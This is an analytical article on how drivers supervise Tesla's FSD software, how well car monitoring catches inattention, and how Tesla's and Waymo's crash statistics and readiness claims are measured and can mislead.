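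Better software can still make a supervised car safer overall, even if drivers become less attentive. The rate of uncaught errors is the software's error rate multiplied by the chance that the driver misses each one. If version 15 needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, as Tesla claims, drivers who used to miss 1 in 100 serious errors would have to miss 25 in 100 to cancel the gain. That would be a huge decline in supervision, although roughly the same share of drivers crashed in Volvo's experiment. More likely, the car gets safer by much less than 25 times, because the driver misses a larger share of the remaining errors.

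One FSD user told Mukherjee and colleagues that trust had to start over with every update. In 2022, an owner described a careful way to supervise the changing software. The owner tried each release on the same sections of road and, if it repeatedly did something really bad on one of them, didn't use it there until the next update.

### How the car checks its driver

The car can try to detect when the driver's attention fades and bring it back. Until 2021, Tesla's Autopilot relied on a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. This sensor can fail to detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and it registers a weight hung on one side as a hand. A cabin camera can follow the driver's head and eyes, which indicate attention much more directly, but it makes mistakes too. One owner told Nordhoff and De Winter that the camera had issued a warning because of sunglasses.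 Another complained that it penalized him for holding a phone even when he was looking at a map.

Cameras and torque sensors also can't detect whether a driver understands what is happening. The drivers who hit the obstacle in Volvo's experiment would probably have passed both checks.

*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports ratings of the safeguards in 14 systems. IIHS engineers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone in both hands. They timed the alerts and checked what the car did if nobody responded. One system was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None caught every form of inattention in the monitoring tests.

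In the category scores in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, FSD Beta did poorly at detecting a problem but fairly well once it had detected one.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
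| Tesla FSD Beta | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |

Tesla could fairly object to parts of this. IIHS tested software from 2023, before a recall that December changed Tesla's driver alerts, so the scores are for an old version. IIHS also marks a system down for changing lanes without the driver's approval, which is one of FSD's main functions. Requiring approval for every lane change would hardly be practical in a product that drives a whole route.

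Another of FSD Beta's poor scores, for how it resumes after a stop in traffic, is harder to dismiss. Both Tesla systems would start moving again even if the driver wasn't looking at the road. A driver who is looking down when the car sets off has already lost part of the three seconds in the red-light example.

Even a good rating wouldn't guarantee protection against a sudden error. IIHS wants audible and visual alerts within 10 seconds of the driver looking away, a third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds, and a slowdown within 35 seconds. Those limits make sense for a driver who has fallen asleep on the highway, but the car at the red light reaches the cross traffic in 3.5 seconds, which can be before the first alert is due.

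### What drivers learn from alerts

IIHS and AgeLab's other study followed 14 people who had never used driver assistance before. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Around half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect.

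The drivers usually responded to warnings within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. Sixteen of those cases ended with Autopilot locking the driver out for the rest of the trip, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles while escalations fell by 64%. As the month went on, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more in the ten seconds before and after each alert. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what to do when the reminder came. If IIHS had counted only escalations, the drivers would have seemed to be getting more attentive. Bainbridge described something similar in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. She noted that people can write down numbers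 "without noticing what they are".

Alerts change driver behavior, but mostly the behavior that the sensor measures. With a torque sensor, drivers learn to nudge the wheel. A camera that checks where the driver is looking should work better, because watching the road is at least part of supervising. The Tesla study can't show how much better, because Autopilot in those cars monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque.

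Stricter alerts also have a drawback, because drivers who get false alarms may come to see the monitor as something to outwit, or stop using the system. In IIHS's survey, though, the vast majority of people who had received reminders found them helpful, including some who also found them annoying. Most respondents also agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew what the lockouts were for.

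### Texting with FSD on

In December 2025, Tesla moved toward looser monitoring of phone use. When an owner asked whether FSD version 14.2.1 let drivers text, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reported that Musk had told shareholders a month earlier that the car was "a little strict" about eyes on the road. Musk said Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics before relaxing the rule, and described texting as "really what people want to do".

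Musk came close to telling customers that they could look away from the road, as drivers can at Level 3, though they remained responsible. Texting while driving was illegal in nearly every state, with or without FSD, and the Model Y owner's manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features.

The argument for letting drivers text while using FSD is that people text anyway. If the car penalizes them for picking up a phone, some will switch FSD off, send the message and switch it back on, and for those few seconds nobody is steering properly. If a driver is going to text regardless, it is probably safer to have FSD on. Distracted driving killed 3,275 people in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA, so a system that protected people during those lapses could save lives.

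But the argument applies only to texts that drivers would have sent anyway. Volvo drivers did more non-driving tasks with their hands and eyes when the system was on, so allowing drivers to text would probably increase how much they text. If FSD made each minute of texting one-third as dangerous but drivers texted for four times as many minutes, the total danger from texting would rise by a third. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real numbers, though the company's cabin cameras could help it estimate how much people use their phones with FSD on and off.

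Texting also leaves a driver less time to correct a mistake. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* found that people with nothing else to do put their hands back on the wheel about 1.3 seconds after a request. Those doing tasks such as reading news or watching videos took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds on average. If texting added the same delay at the red light, a driver who would otherwise have braked after 2 seconds would brake after 2.6 to 3.3 seconds. The car would then stop between 9 and 14.5 meters from where it started, and the conflict point is at 12 meters.

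Musk's condition about surrounding traffic doesn't solve this, because the car has to judge when the traffic is safe enough. If it has mistaken a red light for a green one, it may also have wrongly judged that the driver can safely text. Alexandra Mueller, who led the development of IIHS's ratings, said in Rogelberg's article that safety assessments of driver assistance assume a human who is involved in the driving, so they no longer apply once the company encourages that person to do something else. By the same reasoning, FSD's record under stricter monitoring can't show how safe it will be when drivers are texting.

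Some researchers would help distracted drivers by reversing the roles of driver and software. *Adaptive automation* describes "backup automation", in which the human drives and the software takes control if the driver looks away. De Winter and co-workers tested versions of this idea with 91 people in a driving simulator. They suggested not announcing when the backup is active, so that drivers wouldn't come to rely on it. A driver who picked up a phone would still get help, but would have been driving until then and would already know what the traffic was doing.

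## How safety claims are measured

By November 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than with human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, quoted that figure in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and argued from federal crash reports that FSD's record was getting worse. Both claims could be true, because Tesla compared FSD's crash rate with a human one, while Motorhead compared crashes in 2026 with crashes a year earlier. A buyer can't learn from either comparison how much FSD itself changes the risk of a trip.

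### What "safer than a human" has to specify

Companies can measure safety by counting deaths, injuries, crashes that deploy an airbag, or any contact at all. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites a claim that users of General Motors' Super Cruise had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. Counting only at-fault crashes excludes every crash blamed on someone else, including any that a better driver would have avoided.

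A claim that a system is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. The average for American drivers includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober adult in a new car is much harder to beat. The comparison also depends on the roads, because crashes are several times more common per mile on city streets than on highways.

A safety claim has to be about either the software alone or the software together with its supervising driver. Suppose one system would crash every 50,000 miles by itself, but its drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes. Another would crash every 500,000 miles by itself, and its drivers prevent 9 of every 10. With their drivers, both systems crash once every 5 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure for FSD. Crash statistics from customers' cars can't distinguish between the two systems, even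 though the first would crash ten times as often as the second if the drivers stopped watching.

### How many miles are enough

Serious crashes are rare, so a system can go a long way without one through luck. Suppose its true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To say with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

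*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

If a system has driven *n* miles without a given event, the event's rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* per mile. This bound uses 95% confidence, for which −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the formula to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and 2.996 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Doing so without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

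The shortcut also works for more common crashes. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Three divided by 793,000 gives an upper limit of about 3.8 collisions per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 2 per million, counting both major and minor collisions, so the European result is compatible with FSD being either worse than a human driver or far better.

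Safety ratios based on small samples can change as cars drive farther. Tesla's figure for FSD in Europe fell from 5.2 times fewer collisions after 65 million km to 4.1 times fewer after 102 million km, according to EVWire. A few extra collisions can change the ratio that much, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean FSD got worse.

Tesla has plenty of miles in North America. Its totals for February and May 2026 imply that customers were driving about 600 million miles a month with FSD, or RAND's distance every two weeks. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the company's February update was based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Chance alone would move a count of that size by only about 7% either way. More miles won't fix the problems with Tesla's figures, which come from what the company counts and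 what it compares.

Tesla doesn't publish a death rate, although its cars have driven enough miles for it to estimate one. At the rate RAND used, 4.4 billion miles of ordinary American driving would produce about 48 deaths. According to Koopman, Tesla says it doesn't publish a death rate because a car's automatic crash record doesn't show whether anyone died. He replies that Tesla must report injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also check claims filed with its own insurance business.

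Crash counts reported without miles driven can make a system look more dangerous than it is. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found 236 crashes involving Autopilot or FSD in July 2026, four of them fatal, and called it a record. If those cars drove a billion miles that month, RAND's national fatality rate would predict about 11 deaths. That wouldn't prove Tesla's systems safer, since the national rate includes motorcycles and old cars, but the record may mostly reflect increased use of the systems.

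### The effect of road mix

In a hypothetical case, a system and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities. The system drives 80% of its miles on highways, while humans drive 40% of theirs there.

- System: (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 1.0) = 0.36 crashes per million miles
- Humans: (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 0.68 crashes per million miles

Dividing 0.68 by 0.36 makes the system look 1.9 times safer, though it is no safer on any road. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor, here the type of road, differs between the groups and also affects the outcome.

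The remedy is to compare driving on the same types of road. Tesla does this in its European application, using North American data for January to October 2025. The table compares FSD on cars with Tesla's newer computer to manual driving in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Arterials are major through roads, and urban collectors are busy streets within towns.

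| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Over all roads, the manual rate is 2.5 times the FSD rate. If FSD had kept its own rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, the ratio would have been 1.9. The difference in road mix therefore explains only part of FSD's advantage, since FSD had a lower rate on all four types of road.

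In July 2026, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy made a similar claim, but with a figure far below nine times. He said that cars using FSD went twice as far between collisions as manually driven ones, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*.

A change in the mix of roads a system is driven on can also make it appear to get worse. Motorhead notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the rates in the table, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7%.

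Motorhead's crash counts grew far more than that. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were in use in 414 airbag crashes off the highway, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Much of the increase must come from the growth in miles. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. That would be a worrying trend, but the crash rate could still be lower than that of human drivers.

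### Airbags, tow trucks and five seconds

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A "minor" collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. These definitions let Tesla count crashes automatically, without arguing about fault, which Koopman considers good practice.

Tesla's two collision definitions work less well for people outside the car. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. The pedestrian could die in a collision that meets neither definition. Tesla applies the same definitions to manual driving, so they don't obviously favor FSD, but they leave out some of the harm that matters most to bystanders.

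In an investigation published on May 28, Reuters (2026) described a more serious flaw in the comparison with the average American driver. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag fired, but for other drivers it used federal data on crashes that led to a tow. Many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the total for other drivers included many crashes that Tesla would have left out of its own.

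Tesla's executives had been saying that FSD was ten times safer. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag-deployment crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. By his calculation, which two other researchers checked and agreed with, Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. Benedetti didn't conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

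Tesla defends the tow-truck data as the closest match among three federal sources. One of the others mostly covers crashes with only property damage, and the third covers only deaths. Tesla also notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. These are fair points about the choice of database, but Reuters found that the one Tesla chose also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have avoided the mismatch. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

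In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, from a calculation that had combined it with FSD. The claim fell from ten times to seven, but Tesla kept the tow-truck comparison. If that mismatch still inflates the result about threefold, the current claim of nine times would fall to about three before any other correction.

The figures for human drivers on each road type are also partly estimates. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla took the split between highway and other crashes among its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country. It estimated the national number of minor collisions in a similar way. Tesla's comparison of FSD with American drivers on city streets therefore relies partly on a projection from Tesla drivers.

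Another dispute is over how to count crashes that happen just after FSD switches off. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before the crash. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger.

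A 30-second window probably includes some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD, since a car on a highway can travel half a mile in that time. But the shorter window affects both crash totals in Tesla's comparison, because a crash excluded from the FSD total counts as manual driving. If, hypothetically, the longer window added 20% to FSD's major collisions, its 1.9-fold advantage over manual driving would fall to about 1.6. Tesla could show how much this matters by publishing the totals under both windows.

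Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA dated June 16 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Besides the airbag mismatch, vehicle age and the five-second window, they pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. This could hide some of the worst crashes, but it would distort the comparison with manually driven Teslas only if FSD crashes destroyed the equipment at a different rate than manual ones.

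The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and set a July 6 deadline for answers. They also wanted companies to disclose miles driven, road types and the methods behind any public safety claim. Their analysis draws on Reuters and Koopman, so it doesn't independently confirm either. Mileage is important because outsiders who have only the federal crash reports can count crashes but can't calculate a crash rate.

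### Newer cars and easier miles

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Carmakers of all kinds have added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. Koopman compares Tesla's approach to boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber.

Tesla's February figures were one major collision per 660,000 miles for the US average, one per 2.2 million for its manually driven cars with active safety features, and one per 5.3 million for FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada. FSD's eightfold advantage over the average is therefore the product of a 3.3-fold advantage that Teslas had with FSD off and a 2.4-fold difference between FSD and manual driving.

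Even the 3.3 figure is doubtful. Correcting the US average by a factor of three would put it at roughly one airbag crash per 2 million miles, about the same as for manually driven Teslas. That would be a surprisingly poor result for Teslas, which are much newer than the average US car. Teslas may be driven more in places where crashes are common, or newer cars may have more airbags to deploy.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. It is better than the comparison with the average American because the cars are the same make and record crashes with the same equipment. The cars may still differ in age, because the FSD group in the European application contains only cars with the newer computer, while the manual group appears to contain every Tesla with active safety features.

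Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the maneuvers, and that these may influence when people switch the system on. Research cited by Reuters suggests motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman says FSD may also switch itself off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive the more dangerous miles.

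Suppose, as a second hypothetical, that a fifth of manual miles on a certain road are driven in conditions that make crashes five times as likely, and that nobody uses FSD in those conditions. Manual driving would then average 1.8 times the crash rate of good conditions, since (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8. FSD would look 1.8 times safer even if it prevented no crashes. Real drivers probably don't avoid FSD so consistently, but a weaker effect of this kind, combined with newer cars, could account for a good part of the gap.

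Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence for the software. On urban collectors, FSD's major collision rate fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. Tesla's user base also changed as it grew, so new releases may not explain the whole decline. But version 13 arrived at the end of 2024, and better driving by the software probably explains some of it.

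Tesla could get a much clearer answer about whether FSD reduces crashes by running an experiment. It already gives some owners free trials of FSD. If it chose those owners at random, it could compare all their crashes, whether FSD was on or off, to those of owners who weren't offered a trial. The result then wouldn't be biased by more careful drivers choosing FSD or by drivers using it on easier roads.

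### Separating the software from its driver

Even a perfect experiment of that kind would measure FSD together with the person supervising it. That is the right measure for a customer deciding whether to use FSD as Tesla instructs, but a poor guide to what would happen if the customer stopped watching.

Developers often judge the software by the distance between driver interventions. Reuters reported that two large screens displayed this figure in Tesla's Utah office, where staff label video from customers' cars. One former employee said it "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Seven of the former labelers Reuters interviewed said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their job involved watching its failures, so they know what those look like but are less able to judge how rare they are.

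Interventions are an imperfect measure too, because a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Automatic emergency braking activations are another indication of safety. The system brakes when it detects an imminent collision, which happens far more often than a crash, so differences in safety show up after fewer miles. On North American local streets, Tesla found 84% fewer activations with FSD than with manual driving.

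In Europe, Tesla's engineering drivers used FSD with as little human input as possible, which the company says reveals the system's "true performance". On local streets, emergency braking activated 37 times in 54,000 miles, or 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for customers driving manually. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 481 to 941, so FSD might be somewhat better or worse than manual driving on those streets, but an 84% reduction would put the rate well below that range.

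One possible explanation is that American customers take over before the emergency brakes are needed, while the engineers hold back. European streets may also be harder, and the engineers may have picked difficult routes. Tesla points to the small number of miles and the mixture of software versions. The result for local streets is a reason not to credit the software with all of the improvement seen in customers' cars. It doesn't show that FSD drives badly without help, because on busier European roads the engineers recorded far fewer activations than manual drivers did.

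### Tests and insurance records from outside Tesla

A track test can examine the software without Tesla's data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a Model 3 with FSD version 12.5.5 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site. In one scenario, a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other, a child-sized dummy crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The team ran five cases of each scenario at about 20 mph, with at least one at each of three risk levels, and FSD passed all ten.

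The researchers chose those ten cases to cover different levels of risk, so they weren't a random sample of similar situations. If they had been, the formula for rare events would put an upper limit of 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, on FSD's failure rate. The formula is only approximate for such a small sample, and the exact limit is 26%. A system that hit one child in five could still pass all ten cases about 11% of the time.

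Ten cases can still rule out a very poor system. Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed 21 of 57 cases of the same left-turn scenario in simulation, and 26 of 33 cases with the pedestrian. A system with those failure rates would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing all ten cases, five of each kind. The comparison is rough because Autoware's tests used different cases and a virtual track. Liu and colleagues intended the Tesla test only to show that outsiders could run such a procedure on a commercial car, which it did.

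The researchers can also estimate crash rates without driving hundreds of millions of miles. Their simulator makes dangerous behavior by other vehicles much more common, then corrects for this when counting crashes. If a risky cut-in happens 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Using this method, they estimated that Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They didn't apply it to FSD, which would require running Tesla's software in their simulator.

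Insurers' claims costs are another source of independent evidence, because they don't depend on how the manufacturer defines a crash. In 2024, IIHS, the insurers' research body, found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. Koopman notes that IIHS regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features, and describes Tesla's insurance record on injury and medical claims as "lackluster".

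The Nissan and BMW systems mainly kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance, so the findings may not apply to software that also handles intersections. Tesla's overall insurance record has a different weakness. It covers every mile the cars drive, and in the company's 2025 data, FSD on the newer computer accounted for only about 7% of those miles. If people had driven that 7% manually and crashed at the usual manual rate on each type of road, the fleet would have had only about 3% more major collisions.

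Variation in where owners live and how they drive could easily hide a difference that small. Tesla's unremarkable insurance record in those years is therefore weak evidence against FSD, even though it comes from a more independent source. If FSD really halves crashes, the effect should become much easier for insurers to see as customers do more of their driving with it.

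## When a service is ready to run without a driver

FSD's crash record reflects the software and its supervising drivers together. A company that removes the driver has to know how the software performs alone, because the driver will no longer be there to catch its mistakes. The car also has to take over some of the driver's tasks that few people think of as driving.

### What else the driver was doing

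Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to enforce the limits on its own operating conditions. With other machines, people usually decide when conditions are too bad, as when a pilot refuses to fly in extreme weather. The car also needs a reasonably safe way to respond if it is suddenly outside those limits.

A driverless car that can't handle a situation usually stops, but a stopped car can also do harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Robotaxis have also gotten stuck in groups, once apparently because a concert had overloaded the phone network. Human drivers rarely fail together, but the cars in a fleet share software, so one bad update could affect all of them at once.

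When Waymo's software can't interpret a situation, it can send a query to remote staff. About 70 people oversee the company's 3,000 vehicles at any moment, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. With about one person for every 43 cars, the staff can't watch the road as a safety driver would, and the onboard software makes the split-second decisions.

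Passengers can't take the driver's place either. Waymo lets teenagers as young as 13 ride without an adult in some cities, and Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals.

### Five standards for readiness

The industry has no agreed way to decide when a driverless system is ready, as Waymo (2025) acknowledges. Five standards come up repeatedly, and the same fleet can meet some of them but not others.

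Suppose human drivers in a city have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance. Over the same distance, careful, sober drivers would have 500 and a driverless fleet would have 400. But in 20 of the fleet's crashes, a car would pass a stopped school bus and hit a child, compared with 5 for the city's human drivers.

| Standard | What it compares | Result for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than an average driver | 400 crashes against 1,000 | Passes |
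| No worse than a careful driver | 400 crashes against 500 | Passes overall, fails at school buses |
| Net reduction in harm | All crashes, weighted by severity | Passes unless a school-bus crash is over 41 times as bad as the others |
| No unreasonable risk to any group | For children at school buses, 20 crashes against 5 | Fails |
| Reviewed safety case | The company's argument and evidence on each hazard | Depends on how well the company examined school buses |

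People disagree about whether the average driver is too easy a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state highway safety offices complained that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless" but quietly accept human driving. Streetsblog has the better argument for a commercial service, because no taxi company would hire drivers at random from traffic that includes drunk drivers.

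Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison. It calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). If that means overall safety, good driving elsewhere could still offset bad driving around school buses.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's method for judging whether a service is ready to run without a driver. Waymo simulates situations in which another road user creates a danger, and compares its software's response with that of a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. It sets minimum scores for separate groups of scenarios and checks compliance with traffic law separately. A weakness at school buses can therefore count against the system even if it does well elsewhere, provided someone thought to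 test for it.

Engineers call a net reduction in harm a "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that it is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but all the people it kills are children getting on or off school buses. They doubt the public would accept it, and they are probably right, even though rejecting it would mean more deaths.

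The group standard would rule out that technology, but it has problems too. With enough groups to compare, some will look worse off by chance. Keeping the hypothetical fleet off the road would prevent 15 crashes at school buses but bring back 615 injury crashes elsewhere. Fixing the fault, or keeping the cars away from school routes while buses are running, makes more sense because it would protect the children and preserve most of the benefit.

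A safety case can include any of the other four standards, because the company that writes it also defines what "safe" means. It is useful because the company has to write down specific claims that a reviewer can challenge. If the company claims that its cars stop for school buses and one doesn't, the company has to explain what was wrong with its evidence. International rules already require such an argument for the type approval of automated vehicles, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

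Waymo bases its launch decisions on twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions, improper stops and behavior around pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues write that reviewers consider the criteria together because nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number. They give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a launch.

### How Waymo and Tesla removed the driver

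Waymo removes the driver in stages, according to its posts from the summer of 2026. First, a specialist sits behind the wheel while the car drives itself. Then the specialist leaves and only employees ride. Next, people on a waiting list can ride, and finally anyone with the app can. In Houston and Dallas, the last two stages were about six months apart.

The company goes back to earlier stages when something changes. In July 2026, it had specialists in its new Hyundai vehicles, and in August it was about to test driverless cars on Dallas freeways before offering those routes to the public.

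Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys and safety monitors on board. The cars covered only 7,000 miles in roughly the first month (Fortune, 2025). Tesla later offered some rides in Austin without a monitor and expanded to Dallas, Houston and Miami, then to Orlando and Tampa in July 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on August 20 that the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised. By December, a crowd-sourced tracker counted more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis.

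Tesla has rolled out the Cybercab even faster. Employees began riding in it on Tesla's Texas factory campus in July 2026, according to EVwire. By early December it was operating in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start service in Miami on December 10.

Both companies started with staff on board and tried new vehicles on employees. They differ mostly in pace, and Tesla expects to go faster. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, told investors in July that the time needed to launch in a new city would "trend towards zero". That could be reasonable if the software already drives well in cities that are new to it, but Tesla has published little that would let outsiders check whether it does.

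### What 380,000 miles can show

On the same call, Elluswamy said Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. He said any reports involved others hitting stationary Teslas.

By the formula for rare events, Tesla's result of no incidents in 380,000 miles rules out only incident rates above 3 ÷ 380,000, or about one per 127,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles on non-freeway roads in the cities where Waymo operates, so a fleet that crashed almost twice as often could still have produced Tesla's result. Drivers with the human rate would have no such crash in 380,000 miles about 21% of the time.

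Waymo had two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles, according to Waymo (2023). At that rate, a service would have about a 47% chance of no such collisions in 380,000 miles. Tesla's count of zero is also hard to compare with these figures because Tesla didn't define "notable" and because the counts for human drivers include crashes in which someone hit their stopped car.

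Those unsupervised miles were 15% of the 2.5 million that paying customers had traveled in Tesla's robotaxis, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced in December may also mix supervised and unsupervised driving. If the share were still 15%, about 1.5 million of those miles would be unsupervised, but the share is probably higher because Tesla has removed more monitors since July.

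### Driverless and human crash rates compared

Waymo has driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for a real comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published in July by researchers at IIHS, is the best one by outsiders. The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then discarded those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred with the automation off.

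For the remaining 736, they read each company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, with freeways excluded for both. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error of 60% to 75%.

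The researchers had to make many judgment calls based on accounts the companies wrote themselves. But the large gap they found between Waymo and human drivers is hard to dismiss, because they counted every uncertain case against Waymo. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but at the human rate it would have had only about one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

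Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people never report to the police. It also weights the human rate for every outcome toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are sensible, but the second seems to make a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. In Phoenix, the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction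 for unreported crashes can explain that gap by itself.

Dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs, so the right human benchmark for San Francisco is probably somewhere in between. But Waymo's crash rate is lower than even the lower human rates. Its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be 55% below IIHS's overall figure of 1.49, with neither adjustment.

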